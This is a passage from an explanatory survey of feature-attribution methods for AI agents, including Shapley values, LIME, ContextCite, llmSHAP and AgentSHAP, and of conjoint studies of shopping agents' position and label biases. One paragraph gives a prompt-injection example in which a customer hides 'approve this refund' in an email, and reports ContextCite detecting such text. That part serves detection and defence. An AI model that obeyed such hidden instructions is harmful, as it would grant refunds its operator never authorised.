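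Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They support this with two experiments, the first using a model trained to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than the conditional one. But the test favours the marginal rule by design, because for a linear model like theirs, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction moves when the feature is set to the average. The test also holds the remaining features fixed, whereas a real applicant who raised their income might also change other entries on the form.

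The other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on them, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had not used. But marginal scores did about as well with a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

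The same disagreement would matter to a shop checking its refund agent for bias. Suppose the shop looks only at loyal customers, half of whom had late parcels. Nine in ten of those with late parcels are furious, and nine in ten of those with on-time parcels are polite. For a furious customer whose parcel was late, the marginal rule gives the delay 0.3 and tone 0, while the conditional rule gives the delay 0.18 and tone 0.12. An auditor checking whether the agent rewards anger needs the marginal scores, because the conditional ones would wrongly suggest that it does.

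An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may want scores that credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional rule gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could likewise use conditional scores to detect that a model's decisions track a protected characteristic its developer deliberately left out. The scores can't show whether the link is justified, and simply checking the correlations might also reveal the link.

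### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Beechey and colleagues use the conditional rule for reinforcement-learning agents, but they have to decide which data to condition on. A classifier usually comes with a dataset, but an agent may not, so they average over the states that the agent visits when it follows its policy. If the agent knows only the features in S, its probability of taking action *a* is

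v(S) = Σ p^π(s′ | s_S) · π(a|s′)

Here s_S is the known part of the current state, and p^π(s′ | s_S) is the share of time the agent spends in state s′, counting only states that match s_S.

Averaging the original policy's action probabilities over all states that share the same values for the features in S gives a new policy. Of all policies that see only those features, this one is provably the closest to the original in mean squared error. Such a policy has to give an action the same probability in every state that looks the same to it, and the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of numbers is their mean. The average is therefore the best imitation of the agent's normal behaviour that the remaining features allow, but the result doesn't show that the agent would behave this way if it lost sight of a feature.

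Their example of a self-driving car that follows road signs shows how much the explanation depends on this assumption. At the first junction, the sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise chooses at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10 miles, and otherwise chooses at random. Both agents always turn right when the whole sign is visible and turn right half the time when none of it is, so the difference of 0.5 is divided between the two features. For agent A, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For agent B, each gets 0.25. Because both cars turn right at this junction, someone watching them could not tell which explanation was correct.

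The averaging rule gives 0.25 to each feature, the same as for agent B. The car's route has only two junctions. The sign at the first shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, and therefore the turn, so they share the credit equally. The split would be the same even if the car's software never read the distance.

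An analyst who could query the car might show it a right arrow with 2 miles and a left arrow with 10. If the car followed the arrow both times, the marginal rule would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. Beechey and colleagues are wary of such tests because a policy's response to an invalid state may have no clear meaning. This objection is strong when the state has a car both parked and travelling at 60 miles an hour, but weaker when it has a road sign that is just absent from this route. They also argue that it matters little whether unused features score zero, since neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. But a feature the agent barely uses would typically score near zero under the marginal rule, while the conditional rule can give it half the credit.

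Real agents may visit too many states for an exact average. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to estimate it. The network receives states that the agent visited, with some features replaced by a value they could never take, and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. States that differ only in the hidden features give the network the same input, so it learns the average of their action probabilities. The impossible value causes no trouble here because the network, unlike the agent, is trained to treat it as "missing".

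### Scores taken directly from the data

In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, Li and Ting (2025) take the objection to unrealistic inputs further. They define an attribution as valid only if the distribution of real data supports it, so the explanation must come from an unmodified dataset. This rules out LIME's randomly generated neighbours of a case and SHAP's usual practice of combining some values from the case with others from the data. Retraining the model for every subset of features would be acceptable but takes too much computation.

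Their own method, DFAX, doesn't remove features at all. It compares how common a feature's value is among cases that received the same decision with how common it is among cases that received a different one:

score = p(value | same decision) − p(value | other decisions)

DFAX needs only a set of cases and the agent's decisions on them, with no further queries. Suppose the four kinds of refund request are equally common. Late parcels then make up 75% of the requests the agent grants and 33% of those it refuses, so "late" scores about 0.42. If tone again matches delivery nine times in ten, "furious" scores 0.33, although tone has no effect on the agent. The method therefore gives credit to correlated features, as the conditional rule does. It also scores one feature at a time. If an agent acted only when exactly one of two facts was true, and all four combinations were equally common, both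 facts would score zero.

Li and Ting tested DFAX on classifiers, not agents, using ten datasets. They replaced features with random values, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence in its original prediction. Lower scores are better, and DFAX averaged 0.32, against 0.46 for the next-best method, 0.52 for SHAP and 0.57 for a random ranking. In a dataset of breast-tumour samples, keeping only the half of the genes that DFAX ranked highest preserved 95.6% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 79.5% for the method that averaged 0.46.

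These tests give the classifier the kind of artificial inputs that Li and Ting's definition forbids. Li and Ting reply that the definition governs how a method builds an explanation, not how researchers evaluate it. But the choice of replacement can affect the evaluation too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that, even for a simple linear model, a deletion test favours one set of attribution methods when it replaces removed features with zeros and another set when it replaces them with random noise.

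## How one decision is divided among its features

Once the analyst has chosen a removal rule, every subset of features has a coalition value. There are several ways to turn those values into one score per feature. If removal again means switching a feature to its other value, the probability of a refund for the loyal customer with the late parcel is 0.1 with neither fact present, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Adding tone to any of these subsets does not change the probability.

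### Removing or adding one feature at a time

Leave-one-out needs only the case, a removal rule and the agent's probabilities. The analyst measures the probability for the complete case, removes one feature, measures again and records the difference, then puts the feature back and moves on to the next:

score of *i* = v(all features) − v(all features except *i*)

The delay scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, loyalty also scores 0.6, and tone scores 0. A customer might want to know each of these scores. The delay's score, for example, is how much lower the chance of a refund would have been if the parcel had come on time. But the scores add up to 1.2, while the whole gap between this customer and the reference case is only 0.8. An extra 0.4 appears only when the delay and loyalty are both present. Removing either one removes that 0.4, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

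The analyst can also start from the reference case and add each feature on its own. Adding the delay raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and so does adding loyalty, so each scores 0.2. These scores measure each feature's effect without the others. They add up to only 0.4, because this time no score includes the extra effect of combining the features.

Leave-one-out can also miss features that matter. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so a bill that all three support would still pass if any one of them withdrew, and leave-one-out gives each party zero. Likewise, if an agent refuses a refund whenever it sees at least two of three fraud warnings, and a customer's account has all three, leave-one-out gives each warning zero, as if the agent had ignored them all. Adding each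 warning alone to an account with none would also give zero, because one warning is not enough for a refusal.

### Fitting a simple model around the decision

LIME removes several features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the system under study, L measures how badly *g* imitates it, π gives more weight to inputs close to the actual case, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*. In the usual version, *g* is a weighted sum of features, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. L is the sum of π · (f − g)² over the sampled inputs. The weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the actual case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

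The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick at random how many features to keep, and which ones.
2. Build the corresponding input and record the system's output.
3. Weight the result by its closeness to the actual case.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.
5. Select a small number of features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.
6. Fit the final coefficients to those features by weighted least squares, and report them as scores.

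For the refund agent, the analyst can use all eight subsets instead of sampling. If each removed feature cuts a subset's weight to a third, the best-fitting model gives delay and loyalty 0.5 each and tone 0. If all subsets have equal weight, the scores for delay and loyalty fall to 0.4 each. If the weight drops off very steeply, they approach 0.6, the leave-one-out score. The scores therefore depend on σ, which neither the agent nor the data determines.

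The fitted model is also slightly wrong everywhere. With scores of 0.5, it predicts a probability of 0.875 for the actual customer, close to the true 0.9, but an impossible −0.125 for the reference customer. A linear model can't reproduce an effect that depends on two facts together. Ribeiro and his co-authors accept that a system may be so non-linear, even near the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest reporting how well the model fits the sampled inputs. They also point out that an explanation can fail because of the features chosen. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain why.

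Random sampling is another source of error, since two runs of LIME on the same decision can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) cites evidence that LIME's scores vary widely when the sample is too small.

Even a rough local model can expose a bad system. Ribeiro and his co-authors explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting" contributed to one prediction, although it has nothing to do with either subject. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

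### ContextCite

A language-model agent may read a customer's email of dozens of sentences, along with a returns policy and an order history. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the surrogate approach to such text. It treats each sentence as a feature and explains the probability that the model gives the response it actually gave.

ContextCite deletes each sentence with probability one half, measures the probability of the original response, and repeats this with new random deletions. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which can take any value, so the linear surrogate can no longer predict a negative probability. It then fits the surrogate with the lasso and uses the coefficients as scores. Unlike LIME, it gives texts with many deletions the same weight as texts with few.

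The lasso works well here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of deletion patterns needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 patterns were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two language models on summaries and question answering. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 patterns, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose deletion lowers the log-probability most. But leave-one-out has to run the model once for every sentence, and one article in the tests had 872 sentences.

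The method can also help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a text it will read. For example, a customer might hide "approve this refund" in a long email. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although some test sets were very small, including one with only twenty examples.

Repetition is a problem for ContextCite, as it is for leave-one-out. If the customer mentions the delay in five sentences, the response may change only when all five are deleted, and a linear model fits that behavior badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out some deletion patterns to check the linear model's predictions.

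A response can also depend on the text indirectly. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. ContextCite may find no source for the second statement because it follows from the first, which stays in place during the test. Similarly, when an agent writes "the parcel was late" and then "I will grant the refund", the delivery record may appear irrelevant if the analyst scores only the second sentence.

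### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value deals with combinations by averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which features can be added. Grouping together the orders in which the same set S comes before feature *i* gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of features in S, and *d* is the total number of features. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before *i* in a random order.

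The refund agent's three features have six possible orders. The delay adds 0.2 in the three orders where it comes before loyalty and 0.6 in the three where it comes after. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Loyalty's is also 0.4, and tone adds nothing in any order.

| Method | Late | Loyal | Tone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Each feature added alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
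| Linear surrogate, weight cut to a third per removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 0.8 that needs explaining. They answer a question about division: if the features share the whole change among themselves, how much should each one get? The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

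- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game's values are a weighted sum of the values in two other games, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which the refund agent illustrates. Its coalition values, measured from the starting point of 0.1, are the sum of three simple games. The first is worth 0.2 if the delay is present, the second 0.2 if loyalty is present, and the third 0.4 only if both are. By efficiency and the null-player axiom, the delay gets all of the first 0.2 and loyalty all of the second. By symmetry, they split the 0.4 equally. By linearity, these shares add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for each feature. Any set of coalition values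 breaks down into simple games like these, so the axioms always allow exactly one division.

The null-player axiom does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Dividing the total equally among all the features satisfies those three axioms, but it would give tone a score of about 0.27 rather than zero.

The proof determines how credit for the extra 0.4 is divided, but the division rests on a rule of fairness rather than on new evidence about the agent's behaviour. The axioms hold equally well under any removal rule, so they can't determine which one to use.

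Some evidence suggests that people find the Shapley rule natural. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, adding each alone gives +5, and the Shapley value is 1. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with scores from LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. The study tested whether the division matched intuition, but a division can match intuition without helping anyone predict what a system will do next.

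### When the average hides the effect

An average can also hide how much a feature matters in the actual case. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, measured this in language models that stand in for customers in market research. In one prompt, a model had to choose between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours). Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces (mostly single words), replaced absent words with underscores, and scored each piece by its effect on the log-odds of choosing A.

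Removing "$200" from the complete prompt lowered the log-odds by 1.88, but its Shapley value was only 0.19. Most of the orders add the price to a prompt where many of the other words are missing, and a price means little when the words around it are blanks. Similarly, the word "late" in a long email to the refund agent could have a low Shapley value even if deleting it from the full email would turn a refund into a refusal.

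Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. Mohammadi tested ten small edits to the prompt's wording and layout, one of which put both flights on a single line. That edit raised the log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only one and lowered them by 0.38 when it came after the other nine. Its Shapley value was −0.08, about the same as for an edit with hardly any effect. Mohammadi therefore reports each piece's Shapley value along with its effect when added alone and its effect when removed from the complete prompt. If the pieces don't interact, all three figures are equal. For an agent with ten features, the two extra figures take only about twenty more cases, so they are worth computing to check whether a Shapley value averages over different effects.

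### What the calculation costs

Ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. If the agent returns only an action and the analyst runs each subset 100 times to estimate the action's probability, an exact calculation takes 102,400 calls, while leave-one-out takes 1,100. For the refund agent, which has three features and therefore eight subsets, all the methods together take 800 calls.

The usual way to reduce the computation is to sample orders. The analyst draws *M* random orders, adds the features one at a time in each, and records the change each feature makes. A feature's average change is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, with variance proportional to 1/*M*. In the refund example, the delay adds either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal odds. If the probabilities are known exactly, 100 random orders give the delay's score a standard error of 0.02.

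*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes a simple improvement, which is to follow each order with its reverse. The delay then comes once before loyalty and once after it, so the average is exactly 0.4 after one pair of orders. This method is exact whenever features interact only in pairs, but more complicated interactions leave some error.

An analyst who can see only actions can run each subset once instead of 100 times, counting the result as 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other. A single run is very noisy but right on average, and using the remaining calls to try new orders reduces both this noise and the error from sampling orders. With ten features and 1,000 orders, this takes 11,000 calls, and the standard error of each score is at most about 0.032. The exact calculation takes 102,400 calls and has a limit of about 0.011. Sampling orders therefore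 takes about a ninth of the calls but triples the error limit, roughly the same trade-off as running every subset fewer times. It reduces the number of calls much more when there are more features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, but 1,000 orders take only 21,000 calls, with the same error limit of 0.032.

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers all the scores at once. If no feature ever changes the value by more than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within

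B · √(2 ln(2d/δ) / M) + 2ε

of the truth. Here ε is the largest error in any coalition value. For probabilities, B is at most 1, so with ten features, 1,000 orders and 95% confidence, the first term is about 0.11. Typical errors are much smaller, because the bound allows for the worst case. The second term doesn't shrink as *M* grows. If the coalition values themselves are wrong, for example because a separate network estimates them badly, more orders only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

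### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee found that a linear surrogate can produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, works like LIME but replaces the closeness weight with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets with the same size as S. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets. In practice, this means that the surrogate must match the agent exactly in the reference case and the actual case, which forces the scores to add up.

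With the refund agent's three features, each of the six remaining subsets has a weight of 1/3. The surrogate must start at 0.1 and its scores must total 0.8, so the best fit is 0.4 for the delay, 0.4 for loyalty and 0 for tone, which are the Shapley values. A surrogate with equal weights and no constraints also gave 0.4, but only because no more than two features interact. If an agent acted only when three facts were all true, that surrogate would give each fact a score of 1/4, while Kernel SHAP would give each 1/3.

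LIME gives more weight to inputs that resemble the actual case, whereas Kernel SHAP gives inputs missing almost every feature as much weight as inputs missing almost none. With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a subset with one feature the same weight as a subset with nine, and 70 times the weight of a subset with five. The axioms require this weighting, which explains why a word's Shapley value can be so far from the effect of deleting it.

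Kernel SHAP saves calls because it uses each one to estimate every score. When the analyst samples orders instead, each result helps estimate at most two scores (*PolySHAP*, 2026). In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, Kernel SHAP was more accurate than sampling for the same number of calls. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the exact values as the sample approaches all 2ᵈ subsets, although practical samples are often far smaller. *PolySHAP* fits a surrogate that includes interactions between features, and in its experiments the surrogate gave more accurate estimates than both Kernel SHAP and sampling orders. *Improving KernelSHAP* adds uncertainty estimates and a way to detect when the scores have settled, so the analyst can stop once the error is small enough.

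Better estimates of Shapley values aren't necessarily better explanations for every purpose. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP and found that deleting the sentences ContextCite picked damaged the response more, especially with few calls to the model. Their test measures how well a method finds the sentences that matter in the complete text. Finding them helps a developer trace an error, but it isn't what Shapley values measure.

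### When the same input gives different outputs

The axioms assume that each subset of features has one fixed value, but a language-model agent may grant a request on one run and refuse it on the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which axioms still hold when outputs vary this way.

If the analyst queries the agent afresh each time a value is needed, the first property to fail is efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty sets. In the Shapley calculation, the value of "late" alone is added when the delay arrives and subtracted when loyalty joins it. These two terms normally cancel, leaving only the values of the full and empty sets in the total. With fresh queries, the first run may be a grant and the second a refusal, so the terms don't cancel and the scores no longer add up to the difference.

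Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by caching the first result for each subset and reusing it. With ten features and one run per query, this also reduces the number of calls from 10,240 to 1,024. They acknowledge that the explanation then makes the system look less random than it is.

Caching a single run can be badly misleading. If the stored run for the loyal customer with the late parcel happens to be one of the agent's occasional refusals, the scores will add up correctly but give a false picture of the agent. Tone may also get some credit. For a new customer with a late parcel, one run with a polite message and one with a furious message would give different decisions 42% of the time by chance. The null-player axiom still holds for the stored results, but it doesn't protect the analyst from this noise because tone appears to make a difference in those results.

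Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it doesn't restore efficiency if the analyst computes a new average each time a subset comes up. The solution is to run each subset many times, store the average and use that figure throughout, as in the calculation with 102,400 calls.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, which calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring features while leaving all the others in place. A window of one feature is leave-one-out, and a window of all the features gives the full Shapley value. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but the scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the features, so two features with identical effects can get different scores. In a test where GPT-4.1 mini suggested a disease from four to ten symptoms, the cached scores stayed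 close to the uncached Shapley values most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and a window of three fell in between. The uncached values used as the standard were also random, so the test measured agreement between methods rather than accuracy.

### Tools as features

An agent's tools can influence its decisions as much as anything in the request. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats each tool as a feature. It removes a tool by running the agent without access to it, so it doesn't need an invented replacement value.

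AgentSHAP first runs the agent with all its tools and stores the response. It then runs the agent with each tool removed in turn, and with a random selection of other subsets of the tools. Each subset's coalition value is the similarity between the embedding of its whole response and the embedding of the stored response. AgentSHAP estimates each tool's Shapley value from these coalition values. With eight tools and half of the possible subsets, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256.

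Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o mini on API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. With three tools and nine prompts, the expected tool scored highest every time. The scores were similar across three repetitions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.945 (identical score patterns would give 1). For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. Horovicz then added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel-booking service. The expected tool averaged 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones, and scored highest for six of seven prompts.

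In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced what Horovicz calls response quality by 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring one reduced it by 0.05. Quality here again means similarity to the original response, the same measure used to compute the scores, so the test shows that the scores reflect how much the response changes, but not whether the tools improved it.

Similarity to the original response doesn't measure whether that response was right. If a faulty calculator led the agent to answer 34 instead of 33, removing the calculator might correct the answer, but the change would still raise the calculator's score. The measure may also give too little weight to small but crucial differences. "Your refund of €40 has been approved" and "Your refund of €400 has been approved" are nearly identical sentences, but the difference matters a great deal to the shop. Two refusals in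 different words may also be rated less similar than a refusal and an approval that share a polite template.

Random variation in wording can also inflate the scores of useless tools. The full set of tools always has a similarity of 1, because AgentSHAP compares the stored response with itself. Every other subset requires a new run, in which the agent may phrase the same answer differently. Removing a useless tool can therefore lower the similarity, which may account for some of the 0.07 that the irrelevant tools received. Rerunning the agent several times with all its tools would show how much rewording alone lowers the similarity.

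A shop could avoid most of these problems with its refund agent by using the probability of granting the refund as the coalition value instead of the similarity of the emails. It could then compare the agent's decisions with and without a tool that looks up delivery records, and count a reworded refusal as the same decision. Horovicz also notes that AgentSHAP doesn't measure how tools work together or the effect of the order in which the agent calls them. If the agent needs one tool to find the order number and another to look up the delivery date, each is useless without the other. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between them, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that the tools work only as a pair.

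## How feature weights are estimated from many decisions

A Shapley value explains one decision. To find out which features an agent favors in general, an analyst can vary the features at random over many decisions and estimate how much each feature changes the probability of a choice. Market researchers do this in conjoint experiments, where shoppers choose repeatedly between invented products whose price, brand and other attributes vary at random. The same method can be used with an agent in place of the shoppers, and because it needs only the features and the choices, it works even when each query returns a single action.

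### The logit model

The standard model of such choices multiplies each of an option's features by a weight and adds up the results:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The total, V, is the option's utility. The probability that the agent chooses option *j* is then

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. This is the logit model. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes the assumption behind the formula. Each utility gets a random addition from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the option with the highest total wins.

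Suppose the weights are 0.8 per star of customer rating and −0.05 per dollar. An extra star then offsets a price increase of 0.8/0.05 = 16 dollars. If one of two products has one more star and costs $10 more than the other, its utility is higher by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.57. If it cost $30 more, the probability would be 0.33.

The analyst uses software to find the weights that would have made the recorded choices most probable. When each choice is between two options, this is ordinary logistic regression.

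The size of the weights also depends on how random the choices are. If both weights in the example were twice as large, a star would still be worth $16, but the agent would choose the better-rated product with probability 0.65 instead of 0.57. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, therefore advise against comparing raw logit weights across models or temperature settings. Effects on the probability of choice and ratios such as dollars per star can be compared.

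### Average effects and randomisation

The average marginal component effect measures a feature's influence without a formula for utility. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it, the analyst changes one attribute from a reference level to another, holds the option's other attributes fixed, and averages the resulting change in the probability of choice over all combinations of those attributes and over the competing options:

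effect = average of [P(chosen | new level, rest) − P(chosen | reference level, rest)]

If the levels are random, subtraction estimates a feature's average effect. Suppose the agent in the example chooses between pairs of products, each randomly given three or four stars and a price of $20 or $30. It will choose 59.3% of the four-star products and 40.7% of the three-star ones, so the average effect of the extra star is 18.5 percentage points. The same calculation gives −11.4 points for the extra $10. The star's effect is about 1.6 times the size of the $10 effect, so a star is again worth about $16.

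The subtraction could give a badly wrong result on a shop's ordinary logs. Suppose the shop always lists the better-rated of two equally priced products first, and its rating is always half a star higher. An agent with a weight of 0.8 per star that ignores position would choose the first product 60% of the time, so it would appear from the log to favour whatever comes first. An analyst can sometimes correct for a recorded rating, but not here, because position and rating never vary separately. The analyst also cannot correct for things the log leaves out, such as the quality of a photograph. Assigning positions at random breaks the link between position and everything else, recorded or not, so any difference in choice rates beyond chance is an effect of position.

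Randomising shows that a displayed feature changed the choice, but not how the agent interpreted the feature. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that a model may treat a high price as a sign of quality. The weight on price would then combine a preference for paying less with an inference that expensive products are better. Randomising features independently can also produce combinations that never occur in real use, as the marginal rule can.

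### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and tested three models in detail: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and was told to pick a good one for a typical person. The experiments covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and started from real Amazon listings.

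For each category, the researchers generated 500 scenarios. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags, and randomly changed the ratings and numbers of reviews. They also multiplied each price by a random factor, which left about two-thirds of prices between 26% below and 35% above the original. They then fitted a logit regression to nearly 4,000 choices per model, with a separate constant for each product to account for its general appeal.

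The model uses the logarithm of price, so a feature's value is expressed as a percentage of the price instead of a dollar amount. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a weight of 1.060 and log price had a weight of −1.623. A seller who gained the tag could multiply the price by exp(1.060/1.623) = 1.92 without making the product less attractive overall. The table gives these price equivalents, and a negative figure is the price cut that would offset a harmful feature.

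| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains "Overall Pick" tag | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gains 0.1 of a star | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Has twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gains "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough because the random factors doubled a price only about 1% of the time. But the position effects are hard to dismiss. All three models favoured the top row, though GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two columns. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened some of the effects in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

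These weights are specific to one version of a model under one set of instructions. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. An instruction to ignore position and prioritise price moved GPT-4.1's weight on log price from −1.6 to −9.2. A shop that estimated its refund agent's weights would have to re-estimate them after each update to the model or the prompt.

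### Seventeen models and thirty people

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. Ten came from OpenAI, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3. The others were two Claude models, two Gemini models, two versions of Llama 4, and DeepSeek R1. Each agent browsed two product pages in a simulated shop and put one product in the basket. The main experiment combined 50 pairs of products with ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", each placed on the first product, the second or neither.

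Having the higher rating raised a product's probability of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. Having the lower price had a significant effect of 15 to 34 points in 13 models. GPT-4.1 Nano mostly chose whichever product it viewed first, an effect of 89 points, so other features could barely affect its choice.

The researchers randomised only the messages here. The products kept their own ratings and prices, so a cheaper product might also have differed in some other way that appealed to the agent. A follow-up tested whether price itself mattered. For pairs selected to have equal ratings, the effect of being cheaper was much larger in most models, rising from 25 to 76 points in GPT-5 and from 30 to 93 in Llama 4 Maverick. When the researchers also edited the pages to make the prices equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage, so the agents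 had been responding to the price itself.

Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the main experiment. A higher rating raised their probability of choosing a product by 5 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, being viewed first by 4 and a message by 9.9. Only the message effect was statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often several times as sensitive as people to the same cues.

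That comparison is between single models and a group of people. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always avoided it because they distrusted low prices, the average effect of price would be zero even though price decided every choice. Thousands of trials on one model don't mix different tastes in this way. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent's choices are more uniform than a group's, which matters a lot to a seller. They are weaker evidence that any one person is less sensitive than an agent.

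### A hotel experiment on newer models

The closest counterpart with newer models is the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, which tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents recommended one of five invented hotels instead of buying a product, so the experiment is not a strict replication. The researchers randomised seven attributes and the order of the list, and collected 3,024 choices per model.

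Averaged over the twelve models, a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the probability of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points. A note that the management replies to reviews added 0.1, which the researchers showed was practically zero. The first hotel in the list had an advantage of only 2 to 4 points over the others, although in Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage was about 26.

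The averages count Claude Fable 5 and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, equally, so they are a poor guide to the newest models. Still, all twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices, as did nearly all the models in the 2025 studies. The certificate was worth anywhere from 0.2 to 29.9 points, depending on the model.

### Agents with known weights

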